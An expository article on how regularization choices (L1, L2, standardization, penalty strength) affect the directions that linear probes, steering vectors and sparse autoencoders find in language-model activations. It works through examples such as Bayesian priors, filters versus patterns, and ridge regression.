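# How regularization choices shape what probes, sparse autoencoders and steering vectors say about a model's concepts

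## How directions are fitted to a model's activations

A neural network such as a language model processes its input in layers, each of which computes long lists of numbers, and the last layer produces the output. An activation is the list that one layer computes for one token (a word or a piece of a word). In Llama-2-7B, an open model of modest size, each activation has 4,096 entries, so it can be treated as a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside such networks, look in that space for human concepts, such as whether a text is in French or whether its tone is polite. They usually look for a direction that corresponds to the concept, which they fit to a sample of activations much as a statistician fits a line to data.

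Fitting a direction requires a rule for choosing among the candidates. The rule measures how well each candidate agrees with the data, and very often it also includes a penalty (or regularizer), which favors some directions over others that agree with the data equally well. Papers tend to treat the penalty as a technical detail. For example, *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (2026), a study of seven open language models, gives the L2 penalty on its classifiers in an appendix. In many fits, though, the data alone do not determine the direction, so the result depends partly on the penalty.

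### Concepts as directions

The simplest guess would be that each concept has its own neuron, that is, its own entry in the activation. Early interpretability work followed that guess, and Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, recount what came of it: single neurons turned out to be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Many researchers have since worked with directions that cut across many neurons at once. The assumption behind this is the linear representation hypothesis. In the form that Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, gave it, an activation x is a weighted sum:

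x = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + z₃a₃ + …

Here aᵢ is the direction of one concept and zᵢ is how strongly that concept is present in the input. Getting zᵢ from the input may take a lot of non-linear computation, because only the last step, from these strengths to the activation, has to be linear.

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) shows that the evidence for this is mixed. Linear classifiers trained on the activations of a network that had learned the board game Othello were only 62 to 75 per cent accurate when the labels were "black" and "white", but 99 per cent accurate when the labels were "mine" and "yours". Some concepts do not lie along a single direction. Language models, for example, arrange the days of the week in a circle. So the strong version of the hypothesis, that every concept is a direction, looks false, while the weak version, that some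 are, is hard to refute. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linearity is well defined only for a given model, layer, definition of the concept and dataset. Such a claim arguably depends on the fitting rule too.

If concepts are directions, a network can hold more than 4,096 concepts in 4,096 dimensions, provided that few of them occur together. Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features occurred often, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90 per cent of the time, it kept all five and arranged them as a pentagon. This packing of more features than dimensions is called superposition. It causes interference, which means that a reading taken along one direction also picks up features in neighbouring directions.

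*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example in which two concepts, each either present (1) or absent (0), share a single dimension, so that x = z₁ − z₂. Reading positive values as concept 1 and negative values as concept 2 fails only when both are present, which is rare if each concept is rare. But the best linear estimate of either concept explains exactly half of its variance, however rare the concepts are. A poor score from a linear classifier therefore doesn't prove that the concept is missing from the activations.

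The number of almost perpendicular directions that fit in a space grows exponentially with its dimension. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, proved that if at most k of m features occur together, a number of dimensions proportional to k² log m is enough to store all m features and read each one linearly within a fixed error.

### Probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders

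A linear probe is a classifier that reads one concept, named in advance, from activations. It computes a score

s = w·x + b

by multiplying each entry of the activation by a weight, adding up the products and adding a constant b. A positive score counts as "concept present". The weight vector w is the probe's direction. The usual way to find it is logistic regression, which adjusts w and b until the scores match the labels of a training set as well as possible. Von Rütte, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2024), in *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space*, did this for truthfulness, humour, creativity and other concepts, with an L2 penalty against overfitting. They also tried a much cruder recipe, the difference of means: average the activations with the concept, average those without it, and subtract. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) puts the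 contrast plainly. The difference of means depends on the two class centres alone, whereas logistic regression optimizes its direction for classification across all the training activations.

A steering vector v serves to change behaviour. While the model is running, the researcher replaces an activation x by

x + αv

and lets the later layers carry on from there; the number α sets the strength of the push. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, built theirs in the common way. For each trait, such as formality or politeness, they wrote 50 pairs of contrasting prompts and took the average difference between the activations of the two prompts in a pair.

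Neither tool can find a concept that nobody thought to name. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few entries of a large dictionary, in two steps:

z = g(Ex + c)  and  x̂ = Dz + d

The encoder matrix E turns the activation into a long list of numbers z, one for each latent, and c and d are constants. The function g is a simple non-linearity, in the plainest case one that replaces negative numbers by zero. The decoder D then adds up the dictionary directions, which are its columns, in the proportions given by z. Training minimizes

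‖x − x̂‖² + λR(z)

averaged over many activations. The left-hand term is the reconstruction error, and R(z) is a sparsity term that grows with the use of latents. According to Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, R is typically the L1 measure defined below, though some variants count the active latents or fix their number outright.

A probe's w and a steering vector's v are both lists of 4,096 numbers, but they aren't estimates of the same thing. Suppose that "cat" adds (1, 0) to an activation and "happy" adds (1, 1). A probe for "cat" that ignores "happy" needs a w perpendicular to (1, 1), such as (1, −1), which gives a score of 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy". But adding "cat" changes the activation by (1, 0), not by (1, −1). The vector (1, −1) is a filter, the direction that best reads the concept, and (1, 0) is the pattern, the direction in which activations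 move when the concept changes. In an SAE, a latent's encoder vector acts as a filter and its decoder vector as a pattern.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, use a change of coordinates to make the difference precise. Stretching one axis of the activation space to twice its length doubles a steering vector's entry on that axis, but a probe's entry must halve to keep its scores the same. Converting one kind of object into the other requires first choosing how to measure lengths and angles in activation space, and using an L2 penalty implicitly makes that choice.

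### Why the data leave a choice

A simple example in three dimensions has two labelled activations, (2, 1, 0) with the concept and (−2, −1, 1) without it. For simplicity, b is zero, and we want a w that scores them +1 and −1. The perpendicular vectors (½, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) both do this, as does every vector of the form (t, 1 − 2t, 0). These vectors all fit the data perfectly but can score new activations differently. For example, (1, −3, 0) scores +½ with (½, 0, 0) and −3 with (0, 1, 0).

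Real probes are often in the same position. Suppose a researcher has 500 labelled activations with 4,096 entries each. Requiring a particular score on every example gives 500 equations in 4,096 unknowns. If the activations are linearly independent, the equations have a solution whatever scores the researcher chooses. The solutions form a flat space of 4,096 − 500 = 3,596 dimensions, so infinitely many probes give identical scores on all the training data. Even more probes fit if the scores need only have the right sign.

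General position is a mild condition. Points drawn from a Gaussian distribution that varies in every dimension satisfy it with probability one, as *Capacity of Group-invariant Linear Readouts from Equivariant Representations* (2021) notes. Real activations may come closer to violating it, for instance if some dimensions hardly vary.

Nothing in this argument depends on what the labels mean. One could assign them by tossing a coin and still find a perfect probe. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof of the exact count. Of the 2ᵖ ways to split p points in general position in N dimensions into two classes, the number that a flat boundary through the origin can separate is

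C(p, N) = 2 × [ (p−1 choose 0) + (p−1 choose 1) + … + (p−1 choose N−1) ]

For three points in a plane, this gives 2 × (1 + 2) = 6 of the 8 possible splits. When p is no larger than N, the sum in brackets includes every binomial coefficient and equals 2ᵖ⁻¹, so all 2ᵖ splits are separable. At p = 2N, half of the splits are separable, so a random labelling of 8,192 points in 4,096 dimensions has a 50% chance of being perfectly separable.

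Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, called a new point "ambiguous" if some perfect separators put it on one side and others put it on the other. With 500 examples in 4,096 dimensions, every new point in general position is ambiguous, because all 501 points can be separated whichever label the new one gets. Cover did not account for the tendency of examples in the same category to cluster. Real activations do cluster, which is why probes work on cases outside their training set. Clustering makes a good direction easier to find but does not reduce the number of perfect separators.

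Testing a probe on fresh examples rules out many bad directions but does not single one out. Von Rütte and colleagues used 384 labelled examples per concept for training and 128 for testing, on models whose activations have 4,096 entries. When they took one token from each response, even a probe that classified all 512 examples correctly would satisfy only 512 conditions, too few to determine a direction with 4,096 entries. With 16 tokens per response, their largest setting, the training activations outnumber the dimensions, but tokens from the same response are hardly independent evidence. With hundreds of thousands of varied examples, the best fit may be unique, and a mild penalty will change it little except along directions in which the activations barely vary.

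Accurate reconstruction alone does not determine an SAE's code z or its dictionary D. Suppose a dictionary for a two-dimensional space holds the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). The activation (1, 1) can then be written as one unit each of (1, 0) and (0, 1), or as about 1.41 units of (0.71, 0.71). With 16,384 latents for 4,096 dimensions, there are at least 12,288 independent ways to change z without changing Dz, though a ban on negative entries limits the size of these changes. Yao and colleagues point out that one can also mix the dictionary's directions and undo the mixing in z without changing any reconstruction. A sparsity penalty removes most of this freedom because a mixed code is usually less sparse.

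Whether it removes enough depends on the data. Garg and colleagues cite a classical theorem that if a suitable dictionary is already known, and an activation is made from few enough of its directions, the code with the smallest L1 norm is exactly the right one. But an SAE has to learn its dictionary along with the code. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) gives a condition under which the dictionary also has no close alternative. If the data contain a rich enough range of feature combinations, any other dictionary that is efficient in size and description length must use at least twice as many features on some input.

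Steering vectors are not unique either. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that you can add to a steering vector v any vector that doesn't affect the output, and the model's behaviour will stay the same for small pushes.

### Losses, penalties and margins

A loss is a number that measures how badly a candidate fits the data. For a logistic probe it is the average of log(1 + e^(−ys)) over the training examples, where s is the score and y is +1 or −1 according to the label; for an SAE it is the reconstruction error. A penalty depends on the candidate solution itself, on w in the case of a probe and on z in an SAE. Fitting minimizes

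loss + λ × penalty

where the penalty strength λ sets how much the penalty counts against the fit. When the classes are separable, a logistic probe with λ = 0 has no best answer at all: doubling w and b together always lowers the loss a little further. One can also read a penalty as an assumption, held before seeing the data, about which solutions are likely.

Most penalties use one of three measures of a vector's size. L1 is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. L2 is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and researchers usually penalize its square. L0 is the number of nonzero entries.

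| Vector | L1 | L2 | L2 squared | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0, 4) | 7 | 5 | 25 | 2 |
| (5, 0, 0) | 5 | 5 | 25 | 1 |
| (0.3, 0, 0.4) | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 |

The L2 penalty is the same for (3, 0, 4) and (5, 0, 0), while the L1 and L0 penalties are both lower for (5, 0, 0), which has only one nonzero entry. Shrinking (3, 0, 4) to a tenth of its size reduces its L1 and L2 penalties but not its L0 penalty. The L2 penalty is also the same for the two codes that rebuild the activation (1, 1), which are (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1.41), but the second code has only one active latent and so has a lower L1 penalty (1.41 against 2) and a lower L0 penalty (1 against 2).

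Some methods pick the direction that maximizes the margin, which *Statistical Mechanics of Neural Processing of Object Manifolds* (2021) defines as the distance from a probe's decision boundary to the nearest example.

In the three-dimensional example, every vector (t, 1 − 2t, 0) fitted the data perfectly. The vector with the smallest L1 norm is (½, 0, 0), which looks like a concept stored in a single neuron, while the one with the smallest L2 norm is (0.4, 0.2, 0), which looks like a concept spread over two. They give the activation (1, −3, 0) scores of +0.5 and −0.2, so the first probe classifies the concept as present and the second as absent. The activations and labels were the same both times, so the difference comes from the penalty, which leaves open what either direction shows about the model.

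## When a penalty amounts to an assumption

Statisticians have a standard way of reading a penalty as an assumption. Suppose that a researcher considers some weight vectors w more likely than others before seeing any labels, and expresses this as a probability distribution p(w), the prior. By Bayes' rule, the probability of w given the labels is proportional to

p(labels | w) × p(w)

The most probable w maximizes this product. Taking the logarithm and flipping the sign turns the product into a sum and the maximum into a minimum, so the same w minimizes

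−log p(labels | w) − log p(w)

which has the form loss + λ × penalty. A logistic probe gives a label y the probability 1/(1 + e^(−ys)), so the left-hand term is the familiar logistic loss, summed over the examples. The right-hand term is the penalty, and its shape depends on the prior.

If the prior treats the weights as independent Gaussians with mean zero and variance τ², the density of each weight wⱼ is proportional to e^(−wⱼ²/(2τ²)), and its negative logarithm is wⱼ²/(2τ²) plus a constant. Summing over the weights gives the squared L2 penalty, with λ = 1/(2τ²). If each weight instead follows a Laplace distribution centered at zero, which has a sharp peak there and longer tails, the density is proportional to e^(−|wⱼ|/b). Its negative logarithm is |wⱼ|/b plus a constant, which gives the L1 penalty, with λ = 1/b. In both cases, a narrower prior gives a larger λ and so a stronger penalty.

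These values of λ hold only when the loss is exactly minus the log-probability of the labels. If the loss is an average over n examples, λ must be n times smaller. In least-squares regression, λ also depends on the noise variance σ². *Regularized Laplacian Estimation and Fast Eigenvector Approximation* (2011) keeps σ² in the formula, and there a Gaussian prior corresponds to λ = σ²/τ². Two papers that report very different values of λ may therefore be using the same prior.

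Suppose a noisy measurement of a single weight w is 0.8, with noise variance 1. With a Gaussian prior (τ = 1), the best estimate minimizes ½(0.8 − w)² + ½w², which gives 0.4. With a Laplace prior (b = 1), it minimizes ½(0.8 − w)² + |w|, which gives exactly 0, because moving w up from zero lowers the loss at a rate of 0.8 but raises the penalty at a rate of 1. If the measurement were 3, the estimates would be 1.5 and 2. L2 shrinks every weight by the same proportion, while L1 shrinks every weight by a fixed amount and sets weights smaller than that amount to zero.

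### Why the reading doesn't work in reverse

Interpretability papers often repeat this correspondence. For example, *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) describes L1 as a "Laplace prior" and L2 as a "Gaussian prior". But the correspondence doesn't imply that anyone who uses L1 has assumed Laplace-distributed weights, or that L1 is the right tool if the weights really are distributed that way.

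A Laplace distribution is continuous, so the chance that a draw from it contains an exact zero is nil. Its draws aren't even close to sparse. Gribonval, Cevher and Davies (2011), in *Compressible Distributions for High-dimensional Statistics*, derived how much of a long random vector is lost when one keeps only its largest entries. If one keeps a fraction κ of the entries of a Laplace draw, the share of the squared length lost is

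1 − κ(1 + log(1/κ) + ½ log²(1/κ))

If a probe's 4,096 weights came from a Laplace distribution, the 410 largest (κ = 0.1) would account for only about 60 per cent of its squared length. For a Gaussian the figure is somewhat lower, at 44 per cent.

Gribonval and his co-authors also showed that L1 can be a poor way to recover a Laplace-distributed vector from random Gaussian measurements. When the number of measurements is less than about 15 per cent of the dimension, the solution with the smallest L2 norm is closer to the true vector than any sparse solution, even one that uses advance knowledge of which entries are largest. A probe with 500 examples and 4,096 weights is below that threshold, at 12 per cent. Real activations are not random Gaussian measurements, so the theorem doesn't show that L2 is better for probes, and at 12 per cent the L2 solution itself misses 88 per cent of the squared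 length. But the theorem does show that a Laplace distribution of weights isn't enough to make L1 the better choice. L1 works well when the true vector has few nonzero entries, whatever their values, or when a few entries are far larger than the rest.

An L1 fit produces zeros because it returns the most probable weight vector instead of, say, the average one. In the example with the measurement of 0.8, the most probable weight under the Laplace prior is 0, but the average weight is 0.39, and there is a 70 per cent chance that the weight is positive. A researcher who held that prior would not believe that the weight was zero. Park and Casella (2008), in *The Bayesian Lasso*, found the same thing in a ten-variable regression on data from 442 diabetes patients. Under a Laplace prior, the posterior medians were close to the ordinary L1 estimates, but none were exactly zero.

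Gribonval (2011), in *Should penalized least squares regression be interpreted as Maximum A Posteriori estimation?*, proved that a penalized fit can have more than one Bayesian interpretation. When an unknown vector with any prior is observed with Gaussian noise, its average given the observation always solves some penalized least-squares problem, but the penalty is generally not minus the logarithm of the prior.

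An extreme case makes the gap easy to see. Suppose that a weight is either +1 or −1, with equal odds, and that a measurement y has noise variance 1. The average weight given y is tanh(y), a number between −1 and 1. The same number minimizes ½(y − w)² + φ(w) with the penalty

φ(w) = w·artanh(w) + ½ log(1 − w²) − ½w²

since setting the derivative to zero gives artanh(w) = y. This penalty is lowest at w = 0. Anyone who took it for a log-prior would conclude that zero was the likeliest weight, although the actual prior rules zero out.

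Gribonval and Machart (2013), in *Reconciling “priors” & “priors” without prejudice?*, explain that a penalty alone doesn't imply a prior, because a Bayesian estimate also depends on how errors are scored. Squared error leads to the posterior average, and an all-or-nothing score leads to the most probable value. They also found that when there are as many independent measurements as unknowns, every penalty that yields a posterior average is smooth. L1 has a corner at zero, so in that setting an L1 fit isn't the posterior average under any prior. The two estimates agree for Gaussian priors, which *On bayesian estimation and proximity operators* (2018) describes as the only exception. Reading L2 as a Gaussian prior is therefore better justified than reading L1 as a Laplace prior, at least in least-squares problems.

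A prior that gives exact zeros positive probability would assign each weight a fixed chance of being zero and spread the remaining probability over a wide range of values. It makes each additional nonzero weight less likely by a roughly constant factor, so it resembles an L0 penalty more than an L1 penalty. Even with such a prior, good predictions don't require a sparse answer. Murray (2017), in *Sparsity and L1 regularization*, recalls that the statistician Radford Neal won a 2003 contest for feature-selection methods with a Bayesian approach that didn't select any features.

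### Why researchers add penalties

A penalty can express a belief about the model. *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance* (Ng, 2004) recommends L1 for problems in which "we believe that many features should be ignored". A researcher who has reason to think that only a few neurons carry a concept can use L1 to build that belief into the fit. L2 is harder to interpret as a belief about the model. *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction* (2026) calls the L2 prior, which centres every coefficient on zero, "a statement of ignorance, not of knowledge".

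More often the penalty is meant to prevent overfitting. Laurent, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2026), in *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages*, trained an L1 probe at each layer of three language models to find the layers that best separate positive from negative words. They write that the penalty served "solely to mitigate overfitting", and they used only the probe's score on held-out words. Their steering vectors were differences of means, and a separate method based on decision trees chose which neurons to steer. It would be wrong to infer that they believe the weights are Laplace-distributed, or to cite their probes as evidence that sentiment is sparse, which they don't do themselves.

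Researchers also choose penalties for convenience. Finding the best probe with few nonzero weights would mean searching through a huge number of subsets of neurons. Among penalties that add up |wⱼ|^q, those with q above 1 don't produce exact zeros, and those with q below 1 aren't convex, so a solver can get stuck in a solution that is only locally best. L1 (q = 1) avoids both problems, and *A Tutorial on Regression Analysis* (2025) attributes its popularity to its convexity. Some penalties are just software defaults. Laurent and colleagues, for example, left the regularization strength in their decision-tree method at the default value of 1.

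An L1 penalty sets the same number of weights to zero whether a researcher adds it to prevent overfitting or because they firmly believe the weights are sparse. But the reason affects how much one can conclude from the result. Independent grounds for expecting sparsity still support the result after the fit, whereas zeros from a default penalty are supported only by the data and the choice of default.

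Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a network on Amazon reviews and fitted sentiment classifiers to its 4,096 units. They preferred L1 to L2 regularization because it performed better with very few labelled examples. Since L1 tends to perform better when most inputs are irrelevant, they took this as a hint that only a few units mattered. When they inspected the contributions of individual units, they found one that tracked sentiment by itself.

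### Rotating and rescaling the activations

A penalty that makes an assumption about weights can also make one about coordinates. Ng proved that rotating all the activations does not change the predictions of a logistic probe trained with an L2 penalty. Rotating the probe's weight vector in the same way preserves both its scores and its length, so the best probe for the rotated data is the old probe, rotated. An L1 penalty lacks this property because rotation can change a vector's L1 norm. The vector (1, 0) has an L1 norm of 1, but rotating it by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71), which has an L1 norm of 1.41.

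In the earlier example with activations (2, 1, 0) and (−2, −1, 1), the L1 solution was (½, 0, 0) and the L2 solution was (0.4, 0.2, 0). If we rotate the first two axes so that the new first axis points along (2, 1, 0), the activations become (2.24, 0, 0) and (−2.24, 0, 1), and the L1 solution becomes (0.45, 0, 0). In the original coordinates, this is (0.4, 0.2, 0), the same as the L2 solution. The L1 probe now uses two neurons instead of one, and it classifies (1, −3, 0) the other way. The L1 solution is always sparse in the coordinates used for the fit, so its sparsity is evidence about single neurons only if those coordinates are the neuron basis.

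L1 can have a large advantage when the label depends on only a few coordinates. Ng trained L1 and L2 probes on 100 examples with up to 1,000 inputs, only one of which determined the label, apart from some noise. As irrelevant inputs were added, the L1 probe remained accurate, while the L2 probe's error approached 50 per cent, the rate expected from guessing. In theory, the number of examples that L1 needs grows with the logarithm of the number of irrelevant inputs. For any method that is unaffected by rotation, such as L2, there are problems where the number of examples needed grows at least linearly with the number of irrelevant inputs. A random rotation of Ng's inputs would have removed L1's advantage by spreading the relevant direction over all 1,000 coordinates, while the L2 probe would have performed exactly as before.

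Rescaling the activations changes the solution under both penalties. If we multiply the second entry of each activation by 4, the two examples become (2, 4, 0) and (−2, −4, 1). The second entry now needs a smaller weight to have the same effect on the score, so both penalties favour it more. The L1 solution becomes (0, ¼, 0), or (0, 1, 0) in the original units, so it has switched from the first neuron to the second even though the activations contain the same information. The L2 solution moves from (0.4, 0.2, 0) to (0.1, 0.8, 0) in the original units.

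Standardizing is a rescaling of this sort. It subtracts each neuron's mean and divides by its standard deviation σⱼ, so in the original units an L1 penalty becomes the sum of σⱼ|wⱼ|, and a squared L2 penalty the sum of σⱼ²wⱼ². Weights on neurons that vary little are therefore penalized less. This may be sensible, since raw scales can be arbitrary, but it is a further assumption. Standardizing also makes the L2 penalty depend on the neuron basis, because rotating the activations first would change the standard deviations. Ng makes an exception for this kind of rescaling in his list of rotation-invariant methods.

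Without standardization, the same λ can penalize probes very differently in different models. Laurent and colleagues, who did standardize their probes' inputs, measured activations with lengths of about 25 in Llama-3.2 and more than 10,000 in Gemma-3. If activations are multiplied by 400, a probe can produce the same scores with weights 400 times smaller, which reduces the L1 penalty by a factor of 400 and the squared L2 penalty by a factor of 160,000. A concept may therefore look more widely distributed in one model than in another because their activations differ in scale. A constraint on scale can also cancel a penalty, as Jedryszek and Crook point out for SAEs. If every decoder vector must have length 1, an L2 penalty on the decoder is constant and has no effect.

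### From the fit to a claim about the model

The argument that a penalty can be responsible for an apparent finding has four steps:

1. The activations and labels leave many directions that fit about equally well.
2. The penalty picks one of them.
3. The chosen direction has a geometry characteristic of the penalty, such as having few nonzero weights.
4. So a claim that the concept has this geometry in the model needs support beyond the fit.

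Enough data can outweigh the prior, but the amount needed varies by direction. Consider least squares with noise variance 1 and a Gaussian prior with τ = 1. If activations along different directions are uncorrelated, the estimate along a direction with variance v is, on average, nv/(nv + 1) of its true value, where n is the number of examples. With 100 examples, the penalty removes about 1 per cent of the true value if v = 1, and half if v = 0.01. The penalty can therefore have almost no effect on a probe along some directions and dominate it along others, and the number of examples alone doesn't show which.

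Weakening a penalty does not remove its influence when many solutions fit the data equally well. As λ shrinks towards zero, a penalized least-squares fit approaches the ordinary least-squares fit if there is only one. If there are many perfect fits, it approaches the one with the smallest penalty, so even a tiny λ affects which fit is selected. L1 can still leave more than one solution. If two neurons always have identical activations, every way of dividing a positive weight between them has the same L1 norm, so the split depends on the solver, which may give all the weight to one neuron. L2 splits the weight equally. With no penalty at all, the solution depends on the optimizer or on a fixed recipe such as the difference of means.

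A probe's weights are especially informative when they don't follow the pattern its penalty favours. L2 has no preference for single neurons, so an L2 probe with nearly all its weight on one neuron suggests that the data favour that neuron. Similarly, L1 favours few nonzero weights, so an L1 probe that keeps hundreds of them under a strong penalty suggests that the data favour a distributed solution. Differences in activation scale can mislead, since a neuron with unusually large activations tends to get more weight under either penalty.

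Claims about geometry need more support than claims about accuracy. Held-out examples can test whether a linear probe can read sentiment from a layer, whatever the penalty was. Laurent and colleagues needed only a ranking of layers, so the relevant worry is whether the ranking would have changed under another penalty. A claim that a concept occupies one neuron, or that it is spread over many, is much more vulnerable to the choice of penalty, unless separate evidence supports the prior.

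Radford and colleagues had some further evidence for their sentiment unit. A threshold on that unit alone classified 92.30 per cent of a set of film reviews correctly, against 92.88 per cent with all 4,096 units. When they fixed the unit at a positive or negative value while the network generated reviews, the reviews usually had the matching sentiment. Neither result depends on the zeros in an L1 fit. They are good evidence that the unit carries nearly all the sentiment information a linear classifier can use on those reviews, and that it influences the output. Other units could still carry much of the same information, because a redundant copy would add little to the full classifier's accuracy.

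## The L2 penalty and the direction of a probe

An L2 penalty applies equally to every neuron's weight, but it still changes a probe's direction. Without a penalty, the probe points in the direction that best separates the two classes. As the penalty grows, the probe turns towards the difference between the class means. The best separating direction is a filter, whereas the difference of means is a pattern, and the angle between them can be large. Two researchers who use the same data but different penalty strengths may therefore disagree about which neurons carry a concept.

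### Filters and patterns

The two terms come from brain imaging, where researchers train linear classifiers on recordings from many sensors. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, warned against reading the classifier's weights as a map of brain activity. They gave an example with two sensors, one that records a signal of interest plus the heartbeat and one that records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second recording from the first recovers the signal exactly, so the best weights are (1, −1). The heartbeat sensor gets a weight of the same size as the other sensor's, although it records none of the signal.

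The weight vector w of any linear probe, with score s = w·x, is a filter. Its pattern, the change in the activation per unit of score, is the vector a in

x = as + noise

Haufe and colleagues proved that every filter has exactly one matching pattern, provided that the noise is uncorrelated with the score:

a = Σw / (w·Σw)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, which records how much each entry varies and how strongly each pair of entries varies together. The numerator is the covariance of each entry with the score, and the denominator is the variance of the score, so a researcher can find the pattern by regressing each neuron's activation on the score separately. If the signal and the heartbeat are independent and both have variance 1, the filter (1, −1) gives the pattern (1, 0), which correctly leaves out the heartbeat sensor.

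The misleading weight can even be the larger one. In another of their examples, the two classes differ only in the first sensor, but the noise in the two sensors is correlated, and the best classifier has weights (1, 2). The first sensor's correlation with the class label is 0.83, and the second's is almost zero. Combining the two sensors raises the correlation to 0.92.

If we replace the score with the label, coded as +1 and −1 with equally many of each, the same regression gives half the difference of means. The difference of means therefore has the same direction as the labelled concept's pattern.

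### From the best separator to the difference of means

The effect of the penalty is easiest to derive for ridge regression, which fits the labels +1 and −1 by least squares with a squared L2 penalty. Suppose that the classes are equally large and that the activations have mean zero, so that b = 0. The fit minimizes the average of (y − w·x)² plus λ‖w‖². Setting the derivative to zero gives

(Σ + λI)w = Δ/2

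where I is the identity matrix and Δ is the difference of means. The covariance Σ has two parts, the spread within each class and the distance between the classes:

Σ = B + ¼ΔΔᵀ

B is the within-class covariance, assumed to be the same for both classes. The matrix ΔΔᵀ turns any w into a multiple of Δ, so we can move that term to the right-hand side without changing the direction there. This leaves

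w ∝ (B + λI)⁻¹Δ

where ∝ means "points in the same direction as". At λ = 0, the probe is B⁻¹Δ, known as Fisher's linear discriminant. If both classes are Gaussian, no other linear probe separates them better. When λ is much larger than the variances in B, the matrix B + λI is almost a multiple of I, and the probe points along Δ. (With fewer examples than dimensions, B has no inverse, and the path starts from the perfect fit with the smallest L2 norm.)

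Suppose two neurons each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9 within a class, and the concept raises the first neuron's average activation by 1 and leaves the second's unchanged. Then B = [[1, 0.9], [0.9, 1]], Δ = (1, 0), and the formula gives w ∝ (1 + λ, −0.9).

| λ | Direction of w | Angle from Δ | Accuracy for Gaussian classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, −0.9) | 42° | 87% |
| 1 | (2, −0.9) | 24° | 79% |
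| 10 | (11, −0.9) | 5° | 71% |
| very large | (1, 0) | 0° | 69% |

The second neuron is useful because it shares most of the first neuron's noise, which the probe can subtract. A strong penalty removes this advantage. The probe comes to resemble the pattern, but its accuracy falls by 18 percentage points.

In higher dimensions, each direction in which the noise varies independently of the others gets a weight proportional to

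(gap between the class means) / (v + λ)

where v is the within-class variance in that direction. Consider a quiet direction with a gap of 0.1 and a variance of 0.001, and a loud one with a gap of 1 and a variance of 1. Without a penalty, the quiet direction gets 100 times as much weight as the loud one. At λ = 0.1 they get about the same weight, and at λ = 10 the loud direction gets about nine times as much.

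Fitting a probe with an L2 penalty is also equivalent to fitting one without a penalty to noisier activations. Adding independent noise of variance λ to every neuron changes B to B + λI, leaves Δ unchanged, and raises the average squared error by exactly λ‖w‖², which is the L2 penalty. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) traces this equivalence to a 1995 result by Bishop. The equivalence explains why L2 probes avoid directions in which the activations vary little, because the added noise would drown out the signal there.

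Logistic regression has the same strong-penalty limit. When the weights are tiny, the scores are too, and the loss log(1 + e^(−ys)) is approximately log 2 − ys/2. If the two classes are the same size, the only term in the average loss that depends on w is −w·Δ/4. Minimizing −w·Δ/4 + λ‖w‖² gives w = Δ/(8λ), which points along the difference of means.

The soft-margin classifier, or support vector machine, uses the loss max(0, 1 − ys), which penalizes every example that doesn't score at least 1 on the correct side. If λ is so large that no score reaches 1, the loss is 1 − ys for every example. Its average is then 1 − w·Δ/2, and the best weights are Δ/(4λ). Their direction therefore matches the difference of means exactly at any sufficiently large λ.

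When the classes are unequal in size, a logistic probe with an unpenalized constant b still ends up at Δ, but a soft-margin classifier generally doesn't, because b shifts until some examples from the larger class have zero loss and no longer affect the fit. The three methods can also differ when the penalty is weak, because on separable data the logistic and soft-margin probes approach the hard-margin solution, which depends only on the examples nearest the boundary.

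Standardizing the activations also changes the limit. A strongly penalized probe gives the difference of means only if the researcher leaves the activations unscaled. If they are standardized, a strong penalty gives weights proportional to Δⱼ/σⱼ² in the original units, where σⱼ is the neuron's standard deviation. A neuron with a mean shift of 2 and a standard deviation of 4 then gets a smaller weight than one with a mean shift of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.

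### When accuracy cannot choose the penalty strength

In the two-neuron example, accuracy fell as the probe turned, so choosing λ by held-out accuracy would give a small value. But with many correlated inputs, the weights can change greatly while the predictions stay almost the same.

Sharma, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this in physics data in *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression*. One task used 81 features of a material's chemical composition to predict the temperature at which it becomes superconducting. Another used 60 features of a particle's surroundings to predict how far it moves in a simulated glass-forming liquid. In both, many features were near-copies of each other.

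Least squares without a penalty predicted well, but its weights made little physical sense. For instance, the mean and the geometric mean of the atomic mass are strongly correlated, and both correlate with the target in the same direction, yet their weights had opposite signs. More data did not fix the erratic signs, which remained even with 200 examples per feature. At that size the superconductivity model was hardly overfitting, since it explained 73.8 per cent of the variance in the training set and 73.5 per cent in the test set.

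A ridge penalty of 0.1 removed most of the sign flips while keeping predictions good. The weights then tended to have the same signs as the correlations of single features with the target. Theory predicts this because, with standardized features, the weights become nearly proportional to those correlations when the penalty is strong. But Sharma and colleagues caution against taking the smoother weights as the true ones. The weights can change drastically with the penalty strength even where predictive performance is essentially constant, so the strength that predicts best may not be the best for interpretation.

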